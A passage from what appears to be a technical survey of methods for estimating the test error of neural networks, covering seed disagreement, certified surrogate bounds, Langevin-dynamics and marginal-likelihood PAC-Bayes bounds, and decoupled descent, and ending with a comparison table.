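The proof concerns averages over all runs, not a single pair. For the parity learner that flips a coin, the average disagreement is 1/4, the same as its average test error, but any one pair of runs disagrees on either none or half of the inputs. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, reports that disagreement varied very little between pairs of real networks and lists the reason as an open problem. Jiang and Baek also trained 100 copies of a network and found that the calibration was good.

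Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking whether the runs are calibrated on a new dataset requires its labels, and with those one could measure the test error directly. They also found that calibration got worse as disagreement grew, even on data from the same source as the training data. The method is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an engineer most needs a warning. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

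Kirsch and Gal add that the theorem has little to do with SGD. It holds for any model that outputs probabilities, and amounts to saying that a model's error equals the error implied by its own probabilities. In their example, class A is correct 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 20%. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it is wrong 62% of the time, but two samples disagree only 32% of the time.

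Random labels are a hard case for the same reason. No vote is better than chance, so the runs are calibrated only if they spread their votes evenly over the ten classes on every new image. If they share any tendency, such as copying the label of a similar training image, their disagreement falls below the 90% test error. With a deterministic algorithm, the runs always agree, so the disagreement is zero. Unlabelled data don't help with parities either, because the inputs are the same for both candidate functions.

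A newer method does not need the calibration assumption. Whenever a network misclassifies an input, any second model either misclassifies it too or disagrees with the network, so the network's test error is at most the second model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a second model, the surrogate, that already has a good error bound, and measures the disagreement on images that neither model was trained on. The paper tests several kinds of surrogate. All the bounds in the table hold with 99% probability.

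| Surrogate or method | Handwritten digits (test error 0.50%) | CIFAR-10 (test error 5.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Random weights with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Older bound based on partitioning the data | 86.55% | 90.58% |

The guarantee for the best surrogate comes from labelled examples outside its random subset, which in effect serve as a validation set. For the compressed network on CIFAR-10, the bound on its own error was about 20%, and the disagreement added another 15 points. For a very accurate network, most of the bound comes from the surrogate's weakness.

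### Training with noise at several temperatures

The network in the running example fitted true and random labels equally well, but the two can be told apart if training includes a lot of noise. **Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics**, or SGLD, is SGD with random noise added to every step. Researchers usually give the noise level as an inverse temperature, $\beta$, so a low $\beta$ means a lot of noise. The weights then move almost at random, and training can lower the training loss only by fitting patterns that many weight settings can fit.

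Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, turn this into a bound. They start from an idealized algorithm that returns weights $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$ times their probability under a fixed prior. This is the **Gibbs distribution**, which SGLD approximates. If the returned network has zero training loss, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$

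$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{n}\left(A + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\gamma}\right), \qquad A = \int_0^\beta \bar L(b)\,db,$$

where $\bar L(b)$ is the average training loss at inverse temperature $b$. The complexity term is thus the area under the curve of training loss against $\beta$. With 8,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, an area of 300 gives a bound of 7.7%, and an area of about 1,990 gives 50%.

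The proof applies to practical runs of SGLD only if the steps are tiny, on the order of $10^{-7}$, whereas Maurer and colleagues used steps of 0.005 to 0.01. They correct for the difference with random labels, on which the error in a two-class problem is known to be 50%. They compute the area for random labels, find the smallest factor that keeps the resulting bound at or above 50% at every temperature, and multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor. The procedure uses only training data. It assumes that the larger steps distort both areas equally. They sketch an argument for this in linear regression but have no proof for networks.

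The experiments used 8,000 images, with digits split into 0–4 and 5–9, and CIFAR-10 split into animals and vehicles. The table gives the test errors of ordinary SGD and of SGLD at the lowest temperature ($\beta = 64{,}000$), and the calibrated bound for SGLD.

| Data and network | SGD test error | SGLD test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 3.64% | 4.98% | 8.60% |
| Digits, three hidden layers | 3.63% | 5.49% | 13.14% |
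| Digits, LeNet-5 | 3.08% | 3.17% | 3.75% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 14.23% | 17.19% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 14.15% | 17.82% | 28.07% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.33% | 9.03% | 20.30% |

All six bounds are valid and far from vacuous, at 0.7 to 14 points above SGD's test error. They are less useful for comparing networks, because the two fully connected networks had almost the same error under SGD on each dataset but bounds about 5 points apart. On the full ten-class digit task, the bound was 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%.

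The close fit on random labels isn't evidence for the method, because the calibration forces it. The calibration factor also matters a lot. It was 0.77 and 0.89 for the two-layer networks on digits and CIFAR-10, but 0.08 for LeNet-5, where calibration cut the area to about a twelfth. The factor varied by only about 0.02 across ten seeds.

No theorem extends the guarantee to SGD. Maurer and colleagues note that SGD is the zero-temperature limit of SGLD, suggest that bounds at very low temperatures may transfer to it, and call for more experiments. In the table, SGD had a lower test error than SGLD in five of the six cases, so the bounds held for SGD. The method takes sixteen noisy runs, one at each of eight temperatures for both sets of labels, so the researchers used small training sets.

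### The probability of fitting the data with random weights

The area under the temperature curve has a simple meaning if the loss is the classification error. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the area approaches $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior fit every training label. The **marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound**, published by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis in 2020, uses $p$ directly. Leaving out small logarithmic terms, it is

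$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; 1 - p^{1/n}.$$

For two classes there are $2^n$ possible labelings of the training images, and their probabilities add up to 1. A random labeling therefore typically has a $p$ of at most about $2^{-n}$, which makes the bound about 50% or higher. If random weights are more likely to produce the true labels than a random labeling, so that $p$ is $e^{-1000}$ for 10,000 images, the bound is 9.5%. Such probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing weights, so researchers approximate the randomly initialised network by a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide networks. The calculation uses an $n \times n$ table of similarities between training images and requires no training run.

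*Position*, which contains the fragility audit, uses this bound as a baseline. With ResNet-50 and 10,000 clothing images in two classes, the bound rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. It ranked digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and fell with test error as the training set grew. It also passed the pixel-shuffling tests, which the sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measure had failed for ResNet-50.

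The bound depends on the architecture, the starting distribution and the data, but not on the optimizer or the learning rate, so it is stable under changes that hardly affect test error. Unlike sharpness at the edge of stability, it still depends on the labels. But it gives the same value for two networks that differ only in how SGD reached them, such as the ResNet18 networks that Liu and colleagues trained from a random start and a bad one. However, the bound assumes random starting weights, so it does not apply to the second network.

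Even with random starts, the guarantee covers a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, not the one SGD returns. The Gaussian process also can't represent feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representation to the task. Zhang and Louis acknowledge both limits and treat the bound as a reference point for testing other measures.

### Training that keeps the two errors equal

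The other methods leave training as it is or add noise to it. Lovig (2026), in *Decoupled Descent*, changes the algorithm so that its training error tracks its test error. The gap arises because gradient descent uses the same examples at every step. Let $X$ be the matrix of $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each, scaled to length about 1, $\theta_t$ the first-layer weights, $h_t$ their outputs on the training set, and $g_t$ the derivative of each example's loss with respect to its output. For a single hidden unit, the algorithm is

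$$h_t = X\theta_t + \alpha\sum_{s<t} g_s, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\Big(X^\top g_t - \frac{n}{d}\,c_t\,\theta_t\Big),$$

where $c_t$ is the average second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Without the sum and the term with $c_t$, this is ordinary gradient descent.

A gradient step on an example changes the network's output on that example by about $-\alpha$ times the example's entry in $g_t$. The sum undoes these changes, so the corrected output is roughly what the network would give if it had never trained on the example. This is similar to leave-one-out estimation but doesn't need the extra training runs. The term with $c_t$ removes the corresponding bias from the weight update.

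Lovig proves that the difference between training and test error goes to zero at every step as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian clusters and the network has a fixed number of hidden units. An engineer could then use training error instead of validation error to choose the stopping time or the learning rate. The theorem is compatible with the negative results of Gastpar and colleagues because it restricts the data distributions.

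In simulations with 1,000 examples of an exclusive-or problem in 1,000 dimensions, the training and test errors of decoupled descent stayed close. When the signal was weak, gradient descent overfitted, while decoupled descent stayed near the loss of random guessing on both training and test data. Decoupled descent had a lower test loss than gradient descent at medium signal strength, and the two did equally well when the signal was strong. Its training and test errors also matched on 800 images of zeros and eights with artificial noise added, for hidden layers of 3, 9 and 27 units.

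The match was only partial on more realistic data. Lovig trained a small classifier for cats and dogs on 512 features from a pretrained image network, without adding noise. The gap was smaller with decoupled descent than with gradient descent, but still clear. The method also requires full-batch training, and its steps can take longer roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units. It can't estimate the test error of a network that SGD has already trained.

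### The estimators side by side

The accuracy figures in the table come from different networks and datasets, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The figure for retraining is the one calculated for the running example.

| Method | Needs from the algorithm | Extra data | Cost | Accuracy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Final weights | None for rankings, labelled data to fit a curve | Up to hundreds of backward passes | Rankings on fixed data with $\tau$ up to about 0.9 | Rescaling, the learning-rate ceiling, new datasets |
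| Leaving out examples | Reruns | None | One to ten runs, or $n$ for leave-one-out | About 1 point | Unstable learners such as parities |
| Seed disagreement | One rerun with a new seed | Unlabelled inputs | One run | Test error 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement | Poor calibration, deterministic algorithms |
| Certified surrogate | Predictions only | Unlabelled inputs | Training the surrogate | 1.8% for a true 0.5%, 17% for a true 6% | Surrogates much weaker than the network |
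| Noisy training | Runs with added noise | None | Sixteen runs | 0.7 to 14 points above SGD's error | No proof for SGD, unproved calibration |
| Marginal likelihood | Architecture and starting distribution | None | An $n \times n$ matrix calculation | Correct order of datasets and trend with $n$ | Ignores the optimizer and feature learning |
| Decoupled descent | Replacing SGD | None | Slower full-batch steps | Exact in the limit for Gaussian clusters | Real features, minibatches |
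| SGD's variability | Reruns with swapped examples | Fresh labelled examples | One run per swap | No error estimates reported | Can misjudge the gap by a factor of $n$ |
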